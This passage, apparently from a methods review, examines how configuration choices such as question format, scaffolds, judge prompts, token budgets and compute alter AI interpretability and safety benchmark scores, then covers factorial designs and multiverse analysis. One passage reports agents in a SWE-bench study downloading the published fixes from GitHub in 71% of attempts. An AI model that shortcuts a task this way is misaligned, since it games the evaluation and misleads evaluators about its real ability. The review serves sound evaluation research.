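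The clearest case was the Masked Autoencoder, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Its SAE latents showed no more spatial structure than chance, whatever the SAE settings, while the other four models' latents were strongly structured. *Sparse Groundings*, a separate benchmark, also found this model to be the exception among six. A researcher who tested a new SAE only on the Masked Autoencoder could wrongly blame the SAE for the lack of structure. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that most SAEBench metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

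Rankings of SAEs can be reliable even when the image model has a large effect on scores. If SAE A beat SAE B by two points on all five image models, the ranking would hold even if the models' average scores were 50 points apart. In the probe study, by contrast, the benchmarks' averages barely differed, but the best setting reversed between benchmarks. The share of variance that matters for choosing a method is therefore the share due to the interaction between the method and the test object, which Gohil and colleagues' headline figures don't isolate.

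### What a comparison of methods needs

Researchers have to run every method on each of several test models, a crossed design, to estimate that interaction. The models should differ in both the behaviour and how they learned it, since ten behaviours instilled by one training procedure could all share the same easily detected trace. The behaviour should be similarly strong across models, and researchers should report its strength in each one.

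Testing interpretability methods on more prompts can't replace testing them on more models. Studies should report the results for each model alongside the average, so that readers can see whether one method performs best on every model or only on models of a certain kind.

The layer also has to be chosen using only information an auditor would have. The lottery study reports each model's best score across two or three layers, but an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't tell which layer is best. In the probe study, probes trained on artificial bugs scored 37% on BigCodeBench at the best layer and 20% at the layer that worked best on the artificial pairs. Choosing the layer on separate BigCodeBench tasks raised the score to 33%, but that requires labelled examples of the real problem, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have.

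## Question format, scaffold and judge in safety benchmarks

Most safety evaluations use only a model's answers, not its activations. The researcher asks a set of questions and counts the safe replies. The resulting score also depends on options such as the question format, scaffold and judge, which interact much as the options in interpretability tools do.

### From one question to one score

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes many questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. An invented example is "A nurse and a builder both took out a loan. Who missed a payment?" The choices are (A) the nurse, (B) the builder and (C) not enough information, and the unbiased answer is C.

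| Step | Options | Possible effect on this item |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Multiple choice or free answer | The model can recognise C instead of having to think of it |
| System prompt | Role, rules, required form of answer | A demand for a single letter leaves no room to explain |
| Scaffold | One direct call, or several calls with tools or critics | Some calls may not include the three choices |
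| Sampling | Temperature, token limit, number of attempts | A long answer may stop before it reaches a letter |
| Answer extraction | First or last letter, treatment of unreadable answers | The "A" in "A nurse might..." could count as choice A |
| Judge, for free answers | The grading model and its prompt | "Probably the builder, but I can't be sure" may or may not count as biased |

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured the effect of several of these options. The study, in its October 2026 version, tested six models from early 2026 on four benchmarks:

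- BBQ (800 items)
- TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite common misconceptions)
- a sycophancy test (500 questions on which the model may simply agree with the user's stated opinion)
- a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench (500 requests, some dangerous and some only dangerous-sounding)

The first three are multiple choice, and a judge model grades the last. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a notepad. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results in a final call.

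The full grid has 62,808 combinations of item, model and scaffold, and 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded records were sycophancy answers labelled Gemini 3 Pro that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Multiple choice against free answers

In a separate experiment, Gringras wrote 220 items in both formats and gave them to five of the models. The experiment included two sets of questions that don't measure safety, MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and factual questions about AI.

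| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Apart from the facts about AI, the gaps range from about 5 to 20 points. But Gringras also scored the two formats differently. A program checked the multiple-choice letters against an answer key, while a language model judged the free answers. If that judge wrongly passed one biased answer in twenty, it could produce the whole BBQ gap even if the models behaved the same way in both formats.

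The available checks can't exclude this. The near-zero gap on facts about AI is only weak evidence that the judge is fair, because it rests on ten items and has a 95% confidence interval of −16 to +15 points. A language model audited 30 of the free BBQ answers and found no lenient grading, but a judge with an error rate of almost 10% could also pass an audit that small. Using the same judge to grade the multiple-choice answers would remove part of the confound.

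A laboratory that published only one question format would rank GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 differently for sycophancy depending on which format it chose. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 resists the user's opinion more often (57.1% against 42.1%), but in free answers Opus does (75.0% against 60.0%). The gap between formats is 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Opus, and a judge that was equally lenient to every model could not explain that difference. However, the judge may prefer one model's style, and each figure comes from 140 answers to 70 items, so the reversal needs repeating with a human grader.

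### Average scaffold effects hide larger ones

In the main experiment, models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences are within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). The drop appeared in all 18 analyses of the data in the study's main robustness check.

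The average drop in scores under map-reduce depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and by about 8 on BBQ, barely changed them on the sycophancy test, and raised them by 8.4 on XSTest and OR-Bench. TruthfulQA and BBQ have the most items, so they count most toward the average. If each benchmark had the same weight, the average drop would be about 5 points.

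The small average for the multi-agent scaffold also combines opposite effects. On BBQ items whose passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while TruthfulQA improved by 4.1 points. The critic's instructions probably explain much of this. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied only the strength of the instructions to check for bias or misconceptions. The strongest bias check lowered BBQ accuracy in every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2, mostly because the models answered "unknown" when the passage contained the answer. The strongest misconception check raised TruthfulQA scores in every model, by up to 18.7 points. With mild instructions, the same four calls changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points.

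Gringras reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in outcomes, about 33 times as much as the choice of scaffold, which explains 0.5%. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark is more relevant to choosing a scaffold, just as interactions are more relevant to choosing an SAE. It explains 1.5% of the variance, about three times as much as the scaffold's main effect.

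Some scaffolds are incompatible with a benchmark's system prompt. Gringras also considered the Recursive Language Model, a scaffold in which the model writes code to examine a long prompt in parts. When the benchmark's restrictive instructions replaced the scaffold's own system prompt, GPT-5.2 did not use the scaffold in any of the ten test cases. A researcher who looked only at final answers could report that the scaffold has no effect on safety, even though it never ran.

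### How map-reduce loses the answer choices

The main suspected cause of the drop under map-reduce is that most of the model's calls never receive the answer choices. In 75 of the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras recorded, the input to the first call, which splits the task, contained markers such as "(A)". Only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions contained them. The final call again received the full question with its choices.

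In the loan example, one call might have to explain why a builder could miss a payment and another why a nurse could. Neither prompt would include "not enough information" as a possible answer. The final call would then have to choose an answer letter based on two speculative explanations.

To test this, Gringras added the choices to every sub-question and repeated 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items:

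| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with choices | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Losing the choices therefore seems to explain most of the drop for Opus and none of it for Llama. The new prompts also told the model to consider the choices, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction. Longer reasoning alone does not cause the drop. When models reasoned step by step with the question intact, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, whereas map-reduce lowered scores on the same items by 5.5 to 30 points.

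The format experiment doesn't contradict this. Free answers scored higher than multiple choice on both BBQ and TruthfulQA, but in that experiment the model saw the whole question and the judge graded its whole answer. Under map-reduce, the model answers fragments of the question freely, and the program still scores a letter. We therefore can't use the format gap to predict even whether map-reduce will raise or lower scores.

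### One scaffold, opposite effects

The sycophancy results show an interaction at its plainest. These are the percentages of answers that resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
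| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

For Opus and Llama, the interaction is 18.8 − (−16.8) = 35.6 points, while the average of their two changes is +1.0. The average over all five models is even smaller and describes neither model. A developer relying on the five-model average would expect map-reduce to leave sycophancy unchanged, but Opus falls from most resistant of the five when asked directly to third under map-reduce.

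Gringras suggests that the difference may depend on whether the sub-questions repeat the user's views. Opus's did so on 50% of items and Llama's on 26%. When Opus's sub-questions repeated the user's views, it resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% otherwise. This explanation is plausible but untested. The two Opus rates come from different items, and DeepSeek's sub-questions repeated the user's views most often (58%), although its score fell by only 4.2 points.

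### Finding the answer in the text

Even multiple-choice scores can depend on how the answer is extracted from the response. Llama 4 often discusses several options before it settles on one. In one BBQ test, scoring the last valid letter in its response instead of the first raised its measured accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%. That increase is about as large as the effect of map-reduce on sycophancy in the same model.

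Gringras also describes two bugs in a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks. The scoring program looked for any capital letter standing alone, so it counted the "I" in "I can determine that..." as an answer. Because one framework produced long replies and another produced single letters, this bug inflated the gap between them to 48 points. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15. The other bug left the answer choices out of the BBQ prompts, so no model ever picked "unknown" and the frameworks appeared to make every model badly biased. Gringras found both bugs by reading the raw prompts and replies.

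Researchers also need a rule for scoring unreadable answers. Map-reduce lowers Opus's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, and by 10.7 points if they are dropped. For Gemini 3 Pro with ReAct, the effect is −1.6 points under the first rule and +0.6 under the second. Counting unreadable answers as unsafe makes sense for a product that must return a usable answer. Dropping them comes closer to measuring the model's judgement, but the remaining answers may not be typical.

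Gringras first used keywords to detect refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench. Switching to a judge model overturned or substantially changed four of five exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek had seemed to become 14.2 points weaker on borderline requests, but with the judge model's scoring, the change was 3.6 points in the opposite direction.

### Twelve instructions for the same judge

Using a judge model adds further options, including how its prompt is written. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same responses with 12 different prompts. The prompts varied in whether they asked the judge to assess the response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three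 wordings, and all 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

These are the percentages of responses that the judge called harmful under four of the prompts:

| Judge prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By claim, expert, wording 2 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
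| By claim, no role, wording 2 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Whole, expert, wording 1 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole, no role, wording 3 | 37.5 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek V3's rate ranges from 13.3% to 37.5%, although its responses never changed. Most of this range comes from wording alone, since three prompts with the same structure and role differed by up to 20.1 points. The third wording gave higher average rates than the other two in all four combinations of structure and role. Zhang attributes this to phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist", but the versions without a role contain no such phrase and show the same pattern. The paper prints the system prompts but only outlines the messages that accompany them, so the cause may lie in those messages.

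The models' order is much steadier than their rates. DeepSeek V3 is the least safe under all 12 prompts. Only two of the 15 pairs of models change order in the published rates, GLM-5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 with Sonnet 4.6. The two models in each of these pairs have similar rates in most rows.

The ranking looks less stable by Zhang's own measure, which is how often at least two of the 12 prompts rank a pair of models differently when the 400 requests are resampled. This happens in 83.6% of samples for GLM-5 and Sonnet, 67.9% for Kimi and Sonnet, and 55.8% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi, though a single dissenting prompt is enough to count. Zhang also calls MiniMax M2's place as the safest model stable, but the prompts disagree about its order with GPT-4.1 in 51.5% of samples, and only DeepSeek V3's place is secure by this measure.

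A stable ranking of models doesn't help readers compare results from laboratories that use different prompts. One laboratory could report 13.3% for DeepSeek V3 using the first prompt in the table, and another could report 21.8% for Sonnet 4.6 using the last prompt. A reader would conclude that DeepSeek is safer, although it ranks as less safe than Sonnet under all 12 prompts.

The effect of the judge prompt also depends on the model being tested. Grading the response as a whole instead of claim by claim raised DeepSeek V3's average rate from about 23% to 30%, but lowered MiniMax M2's from about 2.8% to 0.4%. GPT-4.1's rate moved by at most 2.1 points under any change in wording, so a researcher who tested the judge only on that model would have thought the wording made little difference.

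Much of the instability comes from copyright requests, whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with 5.4 for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons and 3.5 for cybercrime. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for roughly 10 of the 12 points of variation in the average over all six models. The shared definition of harm fits these requests badly, because it is unclear whether a paraphrase of a protected text is "actionable information". A benchmark of weapons questions might be far less sensitive to wording than the headline figure suggests.

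### Disagreement does not identify the right prompt

Zhang's data can't show which prompt is right, because no human labelled the responses. The strict prompt may catch harm that the lenient one misses, or it may flag harmless text.

The disagreement does show that the benchmark's definition of harm allows several readings, and each prompt makes the judge adopt one of them. Averaging over the 12 prompts would not solve this, because if ten were too lenient, the average would be too. To choose a prompt, researchers have to decide what should count as harmful and then compare each prompt's verdicts with labels from people who apply that definition. The responses on which the prompts disagree are the most useful ones to label.

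Zhang also ran a version with three judges and reports that GLM-5 called more responses harmful than Sonnet or MiniMax M2. But each judge had different prompts, and GLM-5 had all of the third wordings. Averaging Sonnet's published rates over the same prompts gives a fairer comparison:

| Prompts | Judge in the three-judge version | Its average rate | Sonnet's rate with the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
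| By claim, wordings 1 and 2 | Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Whole, wordings 1 and 2 | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| All with wording 3 | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

GLM-5 looks like the strictest judge only because it received the strictest prompts. With those prompts, Sonnet was stricter.

Changing the judge can also affect whether a difference is statistically significant. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used two judges to grade three systems that write research reports. Both judges scored Gemini's system above OpenAI's, but the lead was significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge (0.692 against 0.620, p = 0.003) and not with Gemini 3 Flash (0.810 against 0.771, p = 0.219). This is a weaker result than a reversal, because the judges agree on the order and the difference in the size of the lead may be due to chance.

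### A steady average of unsteady verdicts

Zhang ran each prompt once, so random variation in the judge could explain part of the differences. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured that variation on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to difficult coding and mathematics problems. Arena-Hard doesn't test safety, but many safety evaluations use judges in the same way.

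Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge a fixed set of answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 problems. He tested eight judge setups, covering every combination of three options with two settings each. The judge used the original criteria or put accuracy first, explained its reasoning or gave only a verdict label, and was or wasn't shown a description of the task as coding assistance. Yorke ran each setup at least twice at temperature zero, which should make the judge as repeatable as possible.

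Rerunning the default setup moved GPT-4.1 mini's overall score by about one point out of 100, but changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of the problems. The score stayed steady because the changes nearly cancelled. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes shifted in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 in o3-mini's.

Yorke isolated the effect of an instruction by taking the share of outcomes that differed between the two setups and subtracting the average share that changed when each setup was rerun. Switching to accuracy-first criteria changed 26.9% of outcomes, while reruns of the two setups changed 21.2% and 19.3%, an average of 20.25%. The excess is about 6.7 percentage points.

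| Change from the default judge | Change in overall score | Outcomes that differ | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Label only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first and label only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 35.0 |

Three quarters of the 26.9% is noise, but without the rerun, a researcher might attribute all of it to the new criteria. The label-only effect is much larger than noise and comes mostly from ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. The label-only setup also dropped several other instructions, so the missing explanation may not be the only cause.

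Label-only judges were more repeatable, changing just 2.0–7.0% of outcomes on a rerun. But repeatability alone does not make them better judges.

The two judge options hardly interacted in their effect on the overall score. Having the judge output only a label lowered the score by 4.1 points with the original criteria and by about 3.5 with the accuracy-first criteria. This gap of roughly 0.6 points is smaller than the difference between two runs with the same settings. For this pair of models, testing one judge option at a time would have given nearly the right result for the overall score.

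Despite this noise, the overall score is steady enough to compare two models whose scores are far apart. But GPT-4.1 mini's score is so close to its neighbours' that the three default runs would have placed it 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. The noise matters much more when a single verdict from the judge decides whether a response goes to a human for safety review.

### Scaffolds for agents

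An agent that repairs software or probes a network for weaknesses needs a scaffold, usually called a harness in papers on agents, to run commands and manage its history. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples of large score gaps between scaffolds. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

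Gaps like this are often measured from single runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used repeated runs to compare seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. No scaffold was best for every model.

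The scaffold's effect still depended on the model in some cases. On 445 other tasks, OpenCode scored 9.2 points below mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.8-27B, but 1.8 points above it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The likely cause is an interaction between the scaffold and the limit on response length. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts with Qwen, and 33 of those failed.

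On the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points when both ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Chance has probably inflated this lead, because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks.

Network access was another important option. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the internet, and those running on the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access to everything except the model.

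Model rankings depend on the scaffold more in some benchmarks than in others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures agreement between scaffolds on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It reports 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and 0.151 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks and found the same ranking in all three scaffold settings.

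*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the gap between the best and worst model is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. But its statistical model includes only main effects, so a scaffold that helped one model and hurt another could appear to have no effect.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests behaviour closer to safety by measuring how well four models followed a bank's rules of conduct in five scaffolds. The scaffolds' average scores were close, from 87.3% to 92.1%. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four models when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to find the rules by searching (82.1%). The interaction between model and scaffold fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the result is a reason to test each scaffold but not yet a dependable ranking.

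### Token budgets and attempts

An agent's score also depends on how long it may work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, raised the token limits of five benchmarks well above their usual level. Six models took part, and the gains are averages over them:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Raised to | Gain in points |
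|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Some rows are stronger evidence than others. SWE-Bench Pro's budget less than doubled, so its small gain is weak evidence of what a tenfold increase would do. HealthBench's budget rose more than 600-fold, so its result is much better evidence that tokens don't limit performance. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

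How much a larger budget helps can depend on feedback and on the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether each submission was correct and 8.3 when they did not. On FrontierMath, feedback hardly changed the gain (11.9 against 11.4). The two oldest models stopped improving early on FrontierMath, while newer ones generally continued, so a small fixed budget can understate the progress between generations.

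The token limit matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score may reassure people. On 71 hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models the institute tested were still rising at a limit of 50 million tokens, so they are lower bounds on what the models could do with more tokens.

The scoring rule makes the gains look somewhat larger. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and counted a task as solved if any of them was correct, so extra attempts could never lower a score. This rule suits a hacker who can try again until something works, but not a doctor who needs one reliable answer. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, most scores fell.

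A model that runs out of tokens on a task may still fail it with a larger budget. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A much larger budget barely helped, apparently because the model used its tokens unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench generally rose with spending. But on BOTS, which tests how well models investigate attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models.

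### Computing resources and faulty tasks

The machine that runs the tasks is another option that can affect the score. If it has too little memory, a correct program may crash and the agent fails. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026) reported a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. This gap is larger than the margin between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The developers of Terminal-Bench later adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They first ran each task with ample resources, then set limits on time, processors and memory that did not affect the score.

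Defects in the tasks can have a larger effect on scores yet barely change the ranking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958. Two agents tested on the same version would therefore usually have ranked the same way before and after the fixes, but a reader comparing scores across versions could have mistaken the fixes for progress.

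## Designing experiments when every combination cannot be run

Since running every configuration usually costs too much, a researcher has to pick some, and that choice determines which interactions the results can reveal.

### Sixteen runs instead of 32

Suppose a study of autointerpretability scores has five options with two settings each: the text collection (A), the explainer (B), the scorer (C), the wording of the description (D) and the SAE architecture (E). A full factorial design runs all 2⁵ = 32 configurations. Researchers can then estimate every main effect and every interaction, including three-way interactions, in which the interaction between two options depends on a third.

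Five options with two settings each give 32 configurations, and a half fraction runs only 16 of them. To choose the 16, the researcher codes each option's settings as −1 and +1 and keeps the configurations whose five codes multiply to +1. Each setting of an option then appears in eight runs, and each combination of settings for any two options appears in four.

In these 16 runs, A × B always equals C × D × E, so no analysis can separate the interaction between A and B from the three-way interaction among C, D and E. Such effects are called aliased. Every two-way interaction is aliased with a three-way one, and every main effect with a four-way one. If interactions among three or more options are negligible, the half fraction estimates all five main effects and all ten two-way interactions. *The FACTEX Procedure*, a SAS software manual, calls designs like this resolution 5 and recommends them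 when that many runs are feasible.

Some halves work better than others. *Fractional factorial designs*, a set of course notes, describes a 16-run experiment on springs, also with five two-level factors, that chose its half using the product of only four of them, B × C × D × E. In such a half, B × C always equals D × E or its opposite, so an analyst can't tell from the data which pair interacts. Six of the ten two-way interactions are aliased in pairs this way, even though this half takes as many runs as the better one.

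| Design for five two-way options | Runs | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One option at a time | 6 | Each option's effect at the default settings |
| Quarter fraction | 8 | Main effects, if no options interact |
| Half fraction | 16 | Main effects and all pairs, if higher interactions are negligible |
| Full factorial | 32 | Everything |

Factorial designs also need fewer runs for the same precision. Each main effect in the half fraction compares eight runs with eight others, so if one run has a standard deviation of σ, the estimated effect has a standard error of σ√(1/8 + 1/8), or σ/2. Changing one option at a time compares single runs, so matching that precision would take eight runs of each of the six configurations, or 48 in all.

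Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. The difference of differences combines four averages of four runs each, so its standard error is σ, twice that of a main effect. A study just large enough to detect a main effect of 5 points can therefore detect only interactions of about 10 points or more. The half fraction estimates 16 quantities from 16 runs (the overall mean, five main effects and ten interactions), which leaves no data to estimate noise. The researcher has to repeat some runs or already know how much scores vary between reruns.

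When there are few options, researchers may be able to run the full grid, as both Gringras and Zhang did. When there are more, they can test a new judge prompt on saved responses, whereas a new scaffold needs new responses. They can therefore run every combination of the options that reuse saved responses, and only a small fraction of the combinations that need new ones. But applying 16 judge configurations to one set of responses still provides only one sample of the model's behaviour.

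Incompatible options disrupt these designs. If one setting of A can't run with one setting of B, the half fraction loses four of its 16 runs, and the interaction between A and B is undefined. A better design splits the study into parts where every combination is valid, or draws configurations at random from the valid ones.

### Random samples and shares of variance

Random sampling suits studies with many options or with continuous settings such as a learning rate. The researcher draws perhaps 200 valid configurations, runs them, and fits a model that predicts the score from the settings. Functional analysis of variance then splits the predicted score into parts:

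score = f₀ + f₁(option 1) + f₂(option 2) + f₁₂(options 1 and 2)

Here f₀ is the overall mean, f₁ and f₂ are the options' separate effects, and f₁₂ is the remainder, which is due to their interaction. With more options, there are more separate effects and interaction terms.

In the invented SAE example used earlier, method A scored 80 at the sparse setting and 66 at the dense one, and method B scored 70 and 72. The overall mean is 72. The methods average 73 and 71, so f₁ is +1 for A and −1 for B. The sparse and dense settings average 75 and 69, so f₂ is +3 for sparse and −3 for dense. Without an interaction, method A would score 72 + 1 + 3 = 76 at the sparse setting. It actually scored 80, so f₁₂ is +4 there, and it is +4 or −4 in the other cells. The three variances are 1, 9 and 16, so the method accounts for 4% of the variance, sparsity for 35% and the interaction for 62%.

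When a study runs only 200 of thousands of configurations, most combinations have no results, so the shares describe the fitted model. The researcher should check that this model predicts configurations it was not fitted to, because otherwise the shares mean little. The shares also depend on which settings the study includes, as they did for autointerpretability scores.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

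Multiverse analysis tests whether a conclusion holds under every reasonable set of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives to each, discard implausible or invalid combinations, and run the analysis on each combination that remains. If too many remain, the researcher can run a random sample of them.

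Linde and colleagues applied this approach to a study that had found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. Six decisions, such as which keywords count as coverage, gave 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, although some intervals included zero. They also recommend reporting the combinations that fail to compute, which papers usually leave out. Doing this for AI tools would produce a public record of incompatible options.

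A specification curve displays such results by sorting the estimates from lowest to highest and marking below each one the choices that produced it. Gringras drew one for the effect of scaffolds on safety scores, combining three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two rules for unreadable answers into 18 specifications. The map-reduce scaffold lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%. In a broader curve that varied nine choices, 249 of the 256 specifications with map-reduce showed a decrease, and 233 of these were significant.

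Results for the multi-agent scaffold were less consistent. Gringras's main analysis found a small but significant drop in safety, yet 74% of specifications in the broader curve showed a significant improvement. The choice of specifications to include can therefore change the sign of a small effect.

All of these specifications also use the same responses, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation. They can't show how the results depend on anything Gringras fixed before collecting those responses. For instance, all 18 used the map-reduce prompts that usually left out the answer choices.

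The way specifications are found can also bias a curve. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) pooled every analysis that AI agents with opposing viewpoints tried on a question about immigration and welfare. One data choice strongly shifted the conclusion. Analyses based on the number of immigrants in a country tended to reach negative conclusions, while those based on new arrivals tended to reach positive ones. The agents did not make these choices at random. The share of positive results in such a pool depends partly on which agents searched more, so it is not the probability that the claim is true.

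*IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes between reading a multiverse for the spread of its estimates and reading it for which specifications produce which results. The second reading is more useful for AI tools because it can identify the option that reverses a result. However, *IPMAN* argues that the usual plots are poorly suited to it.

### When the multiverse contains bad options

A multiverse can make a sound result look fragile if it includes options that no one should use. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion regressions on four topics in political science and found that even the direction of many effects depended on the specification. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. A critic, Auspurg, set rules for a justified model, and only 1,152 of the 92,160 specifications for one topic met them. Okubo also cites a simulated example from Del Giudice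 and Gangestad in which about 99% of the analyses in a mechanically generated multiverse did not answer the original question.

Okubo's own reanalyses show that the objection applies to some results and not others. In an earlier multiverse analysis, estimates of a job-training programme's effect on earnings ranged from about −$8,500 to +$1,700. The negative estimates came from specifications that ignored people's prior earnings, which no account of how people entered the programme could justify. The defensible specifications gave about +$1,000. But when Okubo reanalysed a much-disputed claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, the effect stayed weak under every reasonable set of assumptions, so that result was in fact fragile.

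The usual reply to the objection is that researchers must first show that the variants measure the same thing. Messing's rule for interchangeable prompts is one way to show this, and it excluded the wording that led to truncated answers.

Such rules do not settle every case. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered Auspurg that what counts as justified is disputed, and that a narrow multiverse can exclude by assumption the uncertainty it is supposed to measure. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) allows for such disputes by classifying decisions as equivalent, non-equivalent or uncertain. It recommends treating a multiverse of uncertain decisions as exploratory.

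Okubo runs a separate multiverse for each set of disputed assumptions. In a study of how much union membership raises wages, the pooled result failed the usual robustness test, and one in five estimates was negative. Researchers disagreed about whether a worker's occupation affects union membership or results from it, so Okubo wrote out seven causal accounts. The wage premium could be estimated under six of them, and it was positive and significant in each. It could not be estimated under the seventh, so the conclusion still depends on which accounts a researcher accepts.

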